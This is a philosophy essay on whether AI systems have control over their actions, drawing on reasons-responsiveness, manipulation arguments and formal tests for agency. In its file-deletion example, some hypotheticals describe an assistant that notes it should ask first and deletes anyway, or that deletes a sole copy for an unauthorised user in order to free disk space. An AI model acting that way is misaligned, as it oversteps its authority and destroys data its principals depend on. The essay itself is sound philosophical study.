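Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, treats having goals of one's own as one requirement among several. He wants to replace the traditional idea of free will with "Responsible Autonomy", which comes in degrees. He proposes that six capacities are jointly necessary for it and assesses current AI against them, calling the assessment a diagnosis rather than a benchmark.

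| Capacity | What it requires | Verschure's assessment of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Simulating possibilities apart from the immediate input | Shallow, because training fixes the system's internal representations |
| Endogenous drive | Goals that arise from the system's own needs | Absent; objectives come from rewards, fine-tuning or prompts |
| Leeway | Generating alternatives from the system's own history and model of the world | Absent; random sampling is not a capacity to do otherwise |
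| Normative self-governance | Inferring norms from dealings with others, weighing them and revising them | Absent; training imposes the norms |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to intentions over time despite disturbances | Approximated by longer memory, and in part by some game-playing agents |
| Experiential ownership | Telling what one has caused from what others or physics have caused | Absent; no loop compares intention, action and outcome with a model of the self |

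The second capacity is the demand for goals of one's own. Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, expresses it mathematically. Each need *k* has a set-point, and the further the agent is from it, the greater the deficit. Before acting, the agent simulates a course of action ξ and predicts how much it would reduce each deficit, written d_k(ξ), on a scale from 0 to 1. Some needs belong to an approach channel (+) and others to an avoidance channel (−), and each has a fixed weight α_k. The agent adds up the predicted reductions in each channel:

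A⁺(ξ) = Σ α_k⁺ d_k(ξ)  and  A⁻(ξ) = Σ α_k⁻ d_k(ξ)

The net drive is A⁺ − A⁻, and the conflict is the smaller of A⁺ and A⁻. Totals of 0.7 and 0.6 give a net drive of 0.1 and a conflict of 0.6. Totals of 0.1 and 0 give the same net drive but no conflict. A single reward score would not distinguish these cases, but the agent needs more evidence before committing itself in the first than in the second.

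Verschure proposes a test for this capacity. The drive should disappear when the experimenter removes the deficit and return when the deficit returns. The system fails if the drive instead follows an external reward or persists after the need is met. The test resembles List's test for difference-making causes, but the experimenter varies a need rather than a belief or an aim.

The theory does not require agents to choose their basic needs. The weights belong to what Verschure calls the agent's constitution, which stays fixed throughout its life. A system that rewrites the limits of its constitution through its own learning fails his test. He also treats where an agent's norms come from as a separate question from whether it can govern itself by them, and he accepts that an indoctrinated agent could meet his criterion for self-governance.

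### Whether the origin of a goal matters

Humans did not choose their basic goals either. Evolution gave us hunger and fear, and our upbringing supplied much of the rest. Solms and colleagues make a similar point in response to the possible objection that they programmed their agent's preferences. They argue that it is unreasonable to demand a mechanism that no program of any kind produced, because human brains would not meet that demand.

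Jaeger could answer that evolution is not an agent and wants nothing from us, whereas programmers want something from their programs. This difference is real, but it does not seem to affect control. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd for them, yet a sheepdog controls its legs as well as a wolf does. A soldier who marches on an officer's order is marching on purpose, even though the order serves the officer's plans.

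Hypnosis seems to support Jaeger, since the *Model Penal Code* does not count acts under hypnosis as voluntary. But the hypnotist and the officer both supply an aim from outside. The relevant difference is more plausibly that the soldier can weigh the order against other things he cares about and, if it is bad enough, refuse. Verschure says something similar about norms: complying with one counts as self-governance only if the agent represents it as a reason that it can weigh and revise. This depends on what the agent can now do with the norm, whoever supplied it. (Cases in which a manipulator implants someone's desires are harder, and theories of responsiveness to reasons have to deal with them.)

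The football argument has the same weakness. The player did not invent the aim of scoring, and her coach may have told her to make the run. Without that aim the run would be pointless, but she would still control how she moved around the defender. The essay shows at most that an AI system's sub-goals get their point from human aims, which does not imply that the system has no control over how it pursues them. A defender of the essay could reply that the player made the aim of scoring her own when she took up football. If so, someone can adopt a goal that began as somebody else's, and we would need to know what a machine would have to do to adopt one.

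Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give an answer that requires neither life nor consciousness in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024). They hold that a system's actions are its own if they reflect its abilities, its surroundings, and what it has learned and experienced as an individual. For example, it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair, and it is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but thought that an architecture with additional modules might be one. They also deny that single-celled organisms act authentically in this sense, since the reactions of these organisms seem to depend on the kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. Jaeger's model agent, the bacterium, would therefore not qualify.

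### Who starts and supervises the machine

In a related argument about collaboration between humans and robots, the philosopher Sven Nyholm says that humans initiate and supervise what a self-driving car does, even if the car has some agency. List replies that a system waiting for instructions may be like an agent on standby. This seems right about control, since firefighters on a night shift wait for someone else to raise the alarm and then work under a commander, but still control their hoses.

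Supervision complicates the question of who has control. Somebody who supervises a self-driving car may be guiding it just by being ready to step in, like Frankfurt's coasting driver. But one person's control need not exclude another's. In a driving lesson, the pupil is driving even though the instructor has a second brake pedal and can stop the car at any moment.

Supervision matters more to responsibility than to control. If the pupil crashes, we may blame the instructor. Much of the appeal of the own-goals view may come from this. Noble and Noble, for example, argue in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* that the real question about AI is agency, not intelligence, and that AI as we now conceive it poses no threat of responsible agency. One can accept that without denying that a machine controls its steering, because controlling something is different from being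 answerable for it.

### Self-maintenance without control

Digestion is a bigger problem for the view. It is a standard example of something we do not control, yet few processes do more to keep an organism alive. If serving an organism's own ends were enough for control, digestion would be a model case. Some of the most deliberate human actions also work against survival. Verschure opens his second paper with Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris who turned down an offer of extraction in 1943 so that she could keep transmitting, and died as a result. He uses her to illustrate the difference between an act and a reflex. A theory that tied control closely to staying alive could not explain her decision.

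Jaeger can avoid the problem because he never claims that natural agency is intentional control. He says that it requires no intention at all, which places it near or below the level of the spider's movements. Self-maintenance might still be necessary but not sufficient for intentional control. The reason would have to be that nothing can have aims unless something is at stake for it. But we usually decide what somebody is aiming at from what they do and what they would do if things were different, without asking whether the aim ultimately helps to keep them alive.

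### Machines that might maintain themselves

Even if self-maintenance were necessary, requiring it would not exclude every artificial system. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-producing processes, and some simple ones have for decades. But he argues that a simulation of a living thing would always be incomplete, and that a computer separates software from hardware, while a cell's "software" helps to make the "hardware" that reads it. To overcome this separation, a program would have to produce its own hardware, for goals of its own. He thinks that is very unlikely with present methods and expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

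Biologists have made a start on building a system that maintains itself. Filosofía en la Red's *Otras formas de mente* describes SpudCell, a synthetic cell that a team under Kate Adamala assembled from non-living ingredients. It feeds, grows, copies its genetic material and divides. But it does not yet maintain itself, because the researchers have to provide it with food, fats, enzymes and ribosomes, and it does not produce its own energy.

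Others would settle for less than full self-production. Solms and colleagues report that Anil Seth, who defends a biological view of consciousness, concedes that a robot with a body could have real needs for energy and for keeping its structure intact, even if it did not produce itself. Solms and colleagues go further, saying that their own agent, whose body is simulated, has something at stake because it moves towards its own "oblivion" when it misjudges its needs. But they also say that the program runs in the same way every time someone starts it. That would disqualify the agent on Jaeger's criterion, because it loses little by dying if its makers can restart it.

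A warehouse robot could already pick up whichever box it is aiming for and correct its grip when a box slips. Engineers could then add systems that let it find its own power and repair its own parts. If Jaeger's account can be extended to such a machine, the robot would now have something to lose, and this might change what we owe it. But its arm would work exactly as before, so it is hard to see why the robot would control the arm any better.

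## The view that control is responsiveness to reasons

A soldier who marches on an officer's order still controls his march if he would refuse a bad enough order. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a general theory on this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, they hold that we control an action if it comes from a process that would have led us to act differently had there been good reason to. Their subject is moral responsibility, so they include some requirements that control alone does not need. But their theory describes in detail what to vary when testing for control, and philosophers have spent years testing it on agents that someone else designed.

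### Control without alternatives

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. Someone with regulative control really could have chosen and done something else. Someone with guidance control guides her behaviour in a distinctive way, whether or not anything else was open to her. (Frankfurt used "guidance" more narrowly, for the adjustment of a movement already under way.) Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control, whereas List made alternative possibilities a condition of free will.

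The case for doing without alternatives comes from another article by Frankfurt, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Nearly everyone then accepted that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, and Frankfurt argued that this is false. Suppose Jones decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If terror makes him forget his own decision and he acts only to escape the penalty, we excuse him. But Jones might be someone who would have given in to the threat but in fact acted only on his original decision. Frankfurt thought that we should then hold him fully responsible, because the threat had no influence on what he did.

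One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and watches him decide. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide the wrong way, Black will use threats, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain to make him decide the right way. But Jones does what Black wants for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses people only if it is the only reason they acted as they did.

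*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom", which holds that Jones had one small alternative because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black intervene. Fischer answers that an involuntary twitch or blush is too flimsy an alternative to matter. If Jones was not responsible because he had no alternatives, adding the possibility of an involuntary blush could hardly make him responsible. Fischer does not think this argument is decisive, but it is fairly persuasive where only control is at issue. A learner driver who turns left of her own accord controls the turn, even if her instructor would otherwise have forced the wheel left.

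Frankfurt remarked that a machine could play Black's part, and a machine could also play Jones's. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a file, and a hidden monitor would have forced the deletion if the assistant's internal states had indicated that it would keep the file. The assistant could not have left the file alone. But as long as the monitor did nothing, the assistant had as much control over the deletion as it would have had without the monitor. To find out how much control that was, an experimenter would have to switch the monitor off and vary the circumstances. Fischer likewise thinks facts about other circumstances matter only because they help describe the process that actually produced the action.

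### Receptivity and reactivity

On Fischer and Ravizza's definition, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out what moderate responsiveness involves:

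- Regular receptivity: there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral.
- Weak reactivity: in at least one such situation, the agent not only recognises the reason but does otherwise because of it.

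Suppose you buy a $50 ticket for the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, you are receptive to at least one reason. But if you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason too, the reasons you recognise form no understandable pattern, and you do not meet the first condition.

Reasons have little effect on a reflex. Someone who gets a puff of air in the eye will blink even if a friend has offered her a thousand dollars not to. Someone with a compulsion may recognise the reasons but be unable to act on most of them. Mele's example is Fred, an agoraphobe who has not left his house in ten years but would leave if it were on fire. Someone who has chosen to stay in this afternoon would go out for a much weaker reason, such as a friend's phone call or better weather.

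That one reaction to a fire is enough for weak reactivity, so Fred counts as responsible for staying indoors. Fischer and Ravizza require so little because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Mele thinks Fred is not responsible. Fischer has since said he could accept a stricter condition, with "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only to extreme reasons would not be enough. A stricter condition seems right for control too. Fred has some control over whether he stays in, but very little.

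Todd and Tognazzini attack the other condition, that the agent be regularly receptive to reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to get a laugh. He can recognise anybody else's pain, including Jessica's, as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. If his receptivity is regular enough, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen what was wrong with it. If it is not regular enough, he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he can see that her pain matters. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the action, not just other reasons. Tony plainly controls his hand, since he would hold back for Jessica, but he cannot hold back because of your pain. It is therefore worth asking which reasons a system can respond to, as well as whether it responds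 to any.

### An assistant that deletes a file

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives formal conditions for holding an AI system responsible, but assumes that the system had control over what it did. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suggests how to check whether it did. Suppose a user asks an assistant, a language model with access to her company's files, to delete an old report, and it does. The deletion alone is poor evidence of control, because a crude script that deletes a file whenever it meets the word "delete" would have done the same. To test for control, an experimenter has to keep the assistant the same and change the circumstances.

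| Change in the circumstances | If the assistant controls the deletion | If a trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the only copy | It warns the user or makes a backup first | It deletes the file |
| The user withdraws the request in time | It stops | It deletes the file, because the word "delete" is still there |
| The user lacks authority over the file | It refuses or checks with the owner | It deletes the file |
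| The user asks for the same thing in other words | It deletes the file | It may do nothing |
| The file has a different name | It deletes the file | It deletes the file, unless the trigger depends on the name |

The last two rows apply List's second counterfactual, under which a system with control should carry on as before when nothing relevant has changed. An assistant that stopped at every small difference would be no more responsive to reasons than the script.

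A programmer could make the script pass the first three rows by adding a check for each. The experimenter should therefore try situations that nobody prepared for, such as a user confusing two files with similar names or a court ordering the company to keep its records. If the assistant also handles these sensibly, its behaviour forms the kind of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. If it hesitates over the only copy of a contract but not over the only copy of a doctoral thesis, it resembles the concertgoer who refuses to pay $5 million but not $6 million. No finite set of tests can rule out a very long list of special rules, but each success in a new situation makes such a list less likely.

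An assistant might also write that it ought to ask first, because the file is the only copy, and then delete the file anyway. It would be receptive to reasons but not reactive to them. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) warns that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but that this does not give them the control needed to act on those judgements. If the assistant held back in just one odd case, such as when the file was its own configuration, it would pass the test of weak reactivity, which is another reason to prefer the stricter version.

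A system can fail some of these tests and still control what it does. A burglar ignores the owner's rights, but he controls his hands and will put the silver down if he hears a dog. An assistant whose overriding aim is to free disk space might, with full control, delete the only copy of a file for a user who has no authority to request it. The experimenter should then vary reasons that bear on that aim, for example by replacing the file with a shortcut whose deletion would free almost no space. If the assistant leaves the shortcut alone, it has control and the problem is its aim. Fischer and Ravizza would still not hold it responsible unless it could recognise some moral reasons.

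The experimenter must also identify which mechanism is responding. If a separate program cancels the deletion when the user withdraws her request, the product as a whole responds to that reason, but the language model does not.

### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism belong to the agent. People make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually while growing up. They come to see that their choices affect the world, and they accept that others may fairly praise or resent them for what they do. Both beliefs must rest on evidence in an appropriate way. Fischer and Ravizza contrast this with an addict who takes a drug because he knows that resisting the urge is futile, and they consider him passive towards his own behaviour.

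One part of the requirement, that agents believe they are fair targets of praise and resentment, raises a problem. Mele imagines Phil, who seems responsible in every other way but has come to think that nobody is a fair target of blame. It would be strange if Phil had escaped responsibility by changing his mind about philosophy. Fischer is willing to drop this part of the requirement and keep the rest.

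A machine might meet what remains of this requirement. An assistant could expect its next command to remove a file because earlier commands did, and stop expecting this once an administrator had revoked its access. Experimenters could test for that. If the assistant said it took responsibility, that would be much weaker evidence, because a language model could have learned the words from human writing. But the requirement seems too strong for control as such, since a spider presumably guides its legs without any belief about its own effect on the world.

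### The manipulated professor and the designed child

Manipulation arguments aim to show that somebody could meet all of these conditions and still not be free. They are directed at compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions in a deterministic world. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is probably the best known. In every case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set, including responsiveness to reasons. The cases differ in what made him reason selfishly:

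1. Neuroscientists alter his brain directly, just before he starts to think about what to do.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life.
3. His community trained him strictly when he was a child.
4. He grew up normally in a deterministic universe.

Most people would excuse Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so we should excuse him in the fourth as well. If determinism is true, Plum is in the same position in the fourth case as everybody else.

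Mele's zygote argument needs only one unusual case. The goddess Diana creates a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. Diana has worked out from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that it will become a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do exactly what she wants. Ernie will be mentally healthy and self-controlled, and he will act after careful deliberation. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

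1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, this origin does not differ in any relevant way from that of a normal zygote.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

A trained AI system resembles Plum and Ernie in that its developers choose data and rewards to get certain behaviour from it. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä think that designed agents, like manipulated humans, lack meaningful control over their actions and so cannot be responsible. Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that a designed agent could be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, though some of the available replies to Hakli and Mäkelä constrain the design more than others.

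### Accepting that the designed agent has control

One reply is to accept that manipulated agents can be free. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends this "hard-line" reply to Pereboom, although the opposite judgement is attractive. Fischer takes a similar line on Mele's Ernie. He starts with an ordinary couple whose contraception fails. Their son grows up in a deterministic universe and thirty years later does the same thing as Ernie. The failed contraception obviously has no bearing on whether the son is responsible for it. It also wouldn't matter if his parents had planned to have him, or even if they had conceived him at a particular moment because they believed that he would then perform this act. Fischer argues that if the parents' intentions are irrelevant, Diana's are too.

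The argument also applies quite well to machines. Suppose two assistants have identical weights, but a company deliberately trained one to tidy up files, while the other resulted from a mix-up with the training data. Both would respond in the same way to every change in the table, so it is hard to see how only one of them could control its deletions.

Fischer does not claim to have proved that Ernie is free. If we start with Diana, we may conclude that nobody is responsible in a deterministic universe. If we start with John and Mary, we may conclude that even Diana's Ernie is responsible. Fischer sees no independent reason to prefer either starting point and calls the result a stalemate. He thinks the same of Pereboom's four cases, which we can read starting from the first or the last.

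### Finding a relevant difference

The "soft-line" reply is that Plum is responsible in some of the cases but not in others. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, classifies Fischer's answer to the four cases as soft-line, at least initially. Fischer argues that the first case differs from the second because direct interference keeps the mechanism from being Plum's own. Pereboom objects that Plum seems to own his mechanism as much in the first case as in the second. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, suggests instead that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities, much as packing keeps a glass from breaking while the glass stays fragile.

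*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) makes a stronger claim about the first case. If direct manipulation undermines intentional agency, an engineer who changed an assistant's activations just before it deleted a file might have taken the deletion out of the assistant's control. That is plausible if the change forces the outcome, but less so if the engineer only makes the assistant care slightly more about disk space and leaves its responses to other reasons intact. *Selective Hard Compatibilism* raises a similar problem about people. According to incompatibilists, a manipulator can control how someone's rational capacities operate without damaging them.

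Other soft-line replies appeal to history. On "bypassing" views, manipulation matters because it gets around the person's capacities for assessing and revising her values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) compares these with views on which it matters that she was subject to somebody else's will. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses a case that helps to separate the two kinds of view, in which Plum grows up among radio signals that affect him directly but are sent at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. If we excuse him here too, the reason cannot be that he was subject to another agent's will.

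Training as a whole is hard to classify on a bypassing view. A network has no values at the start of training, so there is nothing to bypass, and the process resembles a very early upbringing. Retraining a capable model is closer to brainwashing, since it changes the weights without giving the model a reason to change. An instruction differs from both, because the model may be able to weigh it against other things. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) favours requiring a responsible agent to have the right sort of past, not merely to lack the wrong sort. A newly trained assistant might have trouble meeting that requirement, even if its training was innocent.

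These distinctions may well affect whether it is fair to blame someone, but they matter much less to control. A man brainwashed by a cult into hating his neighbour still controls his arm when he throws a stone, because he would hold back if a child ran in front of him. A history of manipulation therefore seems compatible with intentional control, unless the interference forces the action itself.

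### The sceptic's conclusion

Free will sceptics conclude that nobody has the freedom that moral responsibility requires. Pereboom limits his argument to responsibility in the sense of "basic desert", on which a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for having done wrong, whatever good the blame might do. The sceptics have a strong case about basic desert. A hard-liner has to say that Plum can deserve blame even when neuroscientists brought about his selfish reasoning a moment earlier, which is difficult to believe. Fischer's stalemate does not help compatibilists much because, as he acknowledges, it weakens an objection to their view without giving anyone a reason to hold it.

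The sceptic does not need determinism. Mickelson suggests that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, so what he is like is a matter of luck. If that is the right explanation, free will is impossible in any universe, since nobody creates themselves in the required way. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his supposed free will in a way she would not like. He takes her calm as a sign that Ernie cannot do otherwise. This is a good argument against regulative control, but Fischer can accept it because he holds that guidance control is enough.

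If the sceptics are right, being designed does not set machines apart from people, who did not make themselves either. But sceptics can still distinguish a murder from a convulsion, and the distinction matters in practice. Someone who wants to prevent another killing may be able to give Plum reasons not to kill, but giving reasons will not prevent a convulsion. Likewise, if an assistant controls its deletions, explaining why a file is needed should be enough to protect it, but if a trigger causes the deletions, an engineer will have to change the trigger.

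## The view that an agent is what adapts to the effects of its actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Similarly, an assistant that controls its file deletions can stop when they no longer serve its aims, while a trigger that makes an assistant delete files will keep firing however much harm the deletions do.

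This idea is narrower than responsiveness to reasons, since the only reasons that count are the effects of what the system does. It can still include people who act on principle. A truthful witness would not change her testimony if she lost friends over it, but she would choose different words if the court took "yes" to mean "no", so she does adapt to the effects of her words. The advantage of the narrower idea is that Kenton and colleagues can state it precisely enough to look for agents by experiment.

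### Causal graphs and mechanism variables

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. An arrow runs from A to B if changing A, while everything else stays fixed, would change B. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with a probability of only p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U, and the chances of getting the cheese are:

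- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse should therefore go right. But a clockwork mouse that always went right would have the same graph and do just as well. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each ordinary variable, which describes how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness of the ice, p; for U, it is the usual place of the cheese, q; and for D, it is the mouse's policy.

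An experimenter can now change q from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A real mouse that has a chance to learn this will start going left, while the clockwork mouse will keep going right. For the real mouse, an arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D. This arrow points backwards, in a sense, because the cheese comes after the choice. The real mouse should also switch to the left if the experimenter changes only the ice, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again.

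Two further checks distinguish goals from means and side effects. In the first, the experimenter makes the mouse end up in the same place whatever it does. An agent then has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves, so if the policy still changes, something other than the pursuit of cheese must be changing it. In the second, the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

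Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the goals they serve, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must respond to every change in the best possible way, and experimenters must be able to alter every mechanism. The procedure can also go wrong when agents share a goal. In a game where a robot helps a person get what she wants, the procedure attributes the decisions of both to a single agent.

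### Who adapts, and when

Suppose an engineer installs a thermostat that turns on the heater when a room is cold. Somebody then rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep turning it on in the cold, making the room even colder, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if the engineer had known about the rewiring, she would have installed a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

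We can treat a reflex the same way. The pupil narrows in bright light, which keeps some of the light out. If an optical instrument made a narrower pupil let in more light, the pupil would presumably keep narrowing. The reflex responds to light, but it does not adapt when its responses have the opposite effect. Natural selection might eventually produce a different reflex, much as the engineer would install a different thermostat, though natural selection has no aims.

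A program that learns to drive in a computer game is a more complicated case. If the steering is reversed during training, the program learns to steer accordingly. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so if they then change the steering, the program will drive off the road. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

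| System | Change in the effects of its actions | What adapts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | The engineer | When she redesigns it |
| Pupil | Narrowing lets in more light | Natural selection, if anything | Over many generations |
| Frozen driving policy | The steering reverses | The training process | When engineers retrain it |
| Driving program in training | The steering reverses | The program | Over many episodes |
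| Assistant that can take in news of the change | The "delete" command only archives files | The assistant | Within one episode |

In one version of the mouse example, the mouse plays many episodes, each a complete run of the task, and can learn only from earlier ones. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single episode without the mouse noticing, the mouse will go the wrong way. That does not count against its being an agent, because a fair test has to give the system a chance to find out what has changed.

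A language model may adapt to the effects of its actions within a conversation, even though its weights, like those of the frozen driving policy, usually stay fixed while people use it. If it reads that the "delete" command now only archives files, it may look for another command. One could object that its policy has not changed, because the same fixed network still turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text. But by that standard, a person whose brain followed fixed laws would never adapt to anything either. A more useful test is whether the model acts differently in the rest of the conversation after reading about the change, which experimenters can check for each model.

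*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws a similar line. It defines an agent as having something that generates policies, whereas an ordinary process has a program. A Kubernetes operator, which manages other software by fixed rules, is therefore not an agent. A system is an agent if it keeps track of context across conversations, chooses its actions as it goes to pursue a user's objective, and adjusts its approach in response to feedback.

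Asking who adapts also makes Jaeger's claim that machines only serve other people's goals more precise. The thermostat's goal belongs to the engineer in the sense that only she would do anything if the thermostat stopped achieving it. But an assistant that finds a way around a broken tool is doing for itself what the engineer has to do for the thermostat, even if she gave it the goal. Kenton and colleagues often include the process that created a system when looking for agents, because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. But to find out what a device itself controls, we have to leave the process out, or we would credit the thermostat with the engineer's ability to adapt.

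*A Matter of Time* (2026) also gives timescales a central place, in a theory that starts from living things. On this theory, too, a system that maintains itself by regenerating its own parts does not necessarily have agency. To have agency, it must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what will happen.

### Comparing agents with devices

Instead of changing the world to see whether a system adapts, one can compare explanations of what it has already done. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation of this sort. A device hypothesis is a rule that gives the system's output for each input. An agent hypothesis is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly does whatever best achieves it. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

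P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

Here x is the series of inputs and y the series of outputs. M_g(y | x) is the probability of those outputs according to the agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals. M_d(y | x) is their probability according to the device hypotheses, averaged over the possible rules.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses predicted each move from the previous one and the contents of the square ahead. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent hypotheses and 1 in 77 million under the device hypotheses. Both numbers are tiny because any exact series of moves is unlikely.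 Only their ratio matters, and it is about 940 to 1, so the probability that the triangle was an agent is about 0.999.

The triangle was still classified as an agent when it moved inefficiently, taking 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 0.92. Neither the agent hypotheses nor the device hypotheses predicted the random moves well, but the formula covers only these two kinds, so it gives the higher probability to whichever kind predicts the moves better.

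This method and Kenton's can classify the same system differently. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". They think the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead, invites a description as an agent, because it is much easier to say that it wants to win than to list its weights. On Kenton's test, the frozen network would not be an agent, because it would go on playing as before if the rules changed so that the usual winner lost.

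Both verdicts make sense, since a goal can be a good summary of what a system does even if the system would not keep to that goal if circumstances changed. For questions about control, what the system would do after such a change matters more. A reflex that suits its usual surroundings can also look as if it is pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that the comparison might count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that it works badly for a single yes-or-no choice, which is already so short to describe that citing a goal cannot shorten the description.

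### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and non-agent with a score. They start with a possible goal and work out how systems would behave at every level of success in achieving it, from those that always do the worst thing for the goal, through those that act at random, to those that never make a mistake. They then find the level that best predicts the actual system. The score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess. For a single decision with n options, it is:

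score = average of [ln P(action | situation, goal) − ln(1/n)]

P is the probability that the best prediction gives to the action the system takes. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives it an 80% chance of doing so. The average of ln P is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident.

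The score measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, so it depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested policies for crossing a grid without falling off a cliff. A perfect policy scored 37.8 when there was one goal square but only 16.8 when there were three. More policies do well at an easier task, so success at it is weaker evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues also object to Kenton's use of mechanism variables. They say we can draw the same mouse with or without these variables, and Kenton's procedure will find an agent only if we include them. Their score avoids this problem but, unlike the procedure, it covers only the circumstances in which someone has observed the system, and a goal that predicts behaviour well there may fail elsewhere. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different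 places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

They warn against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards giving that output, so a high score would be uninformative. An experimenter has to measure goal-directedness towards something the text affects, such as whether a file survives or a flight gets booked. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of how an agent's behaviour holds up under controlled changes to its environment with an examination of the agent's internal representations.

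### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

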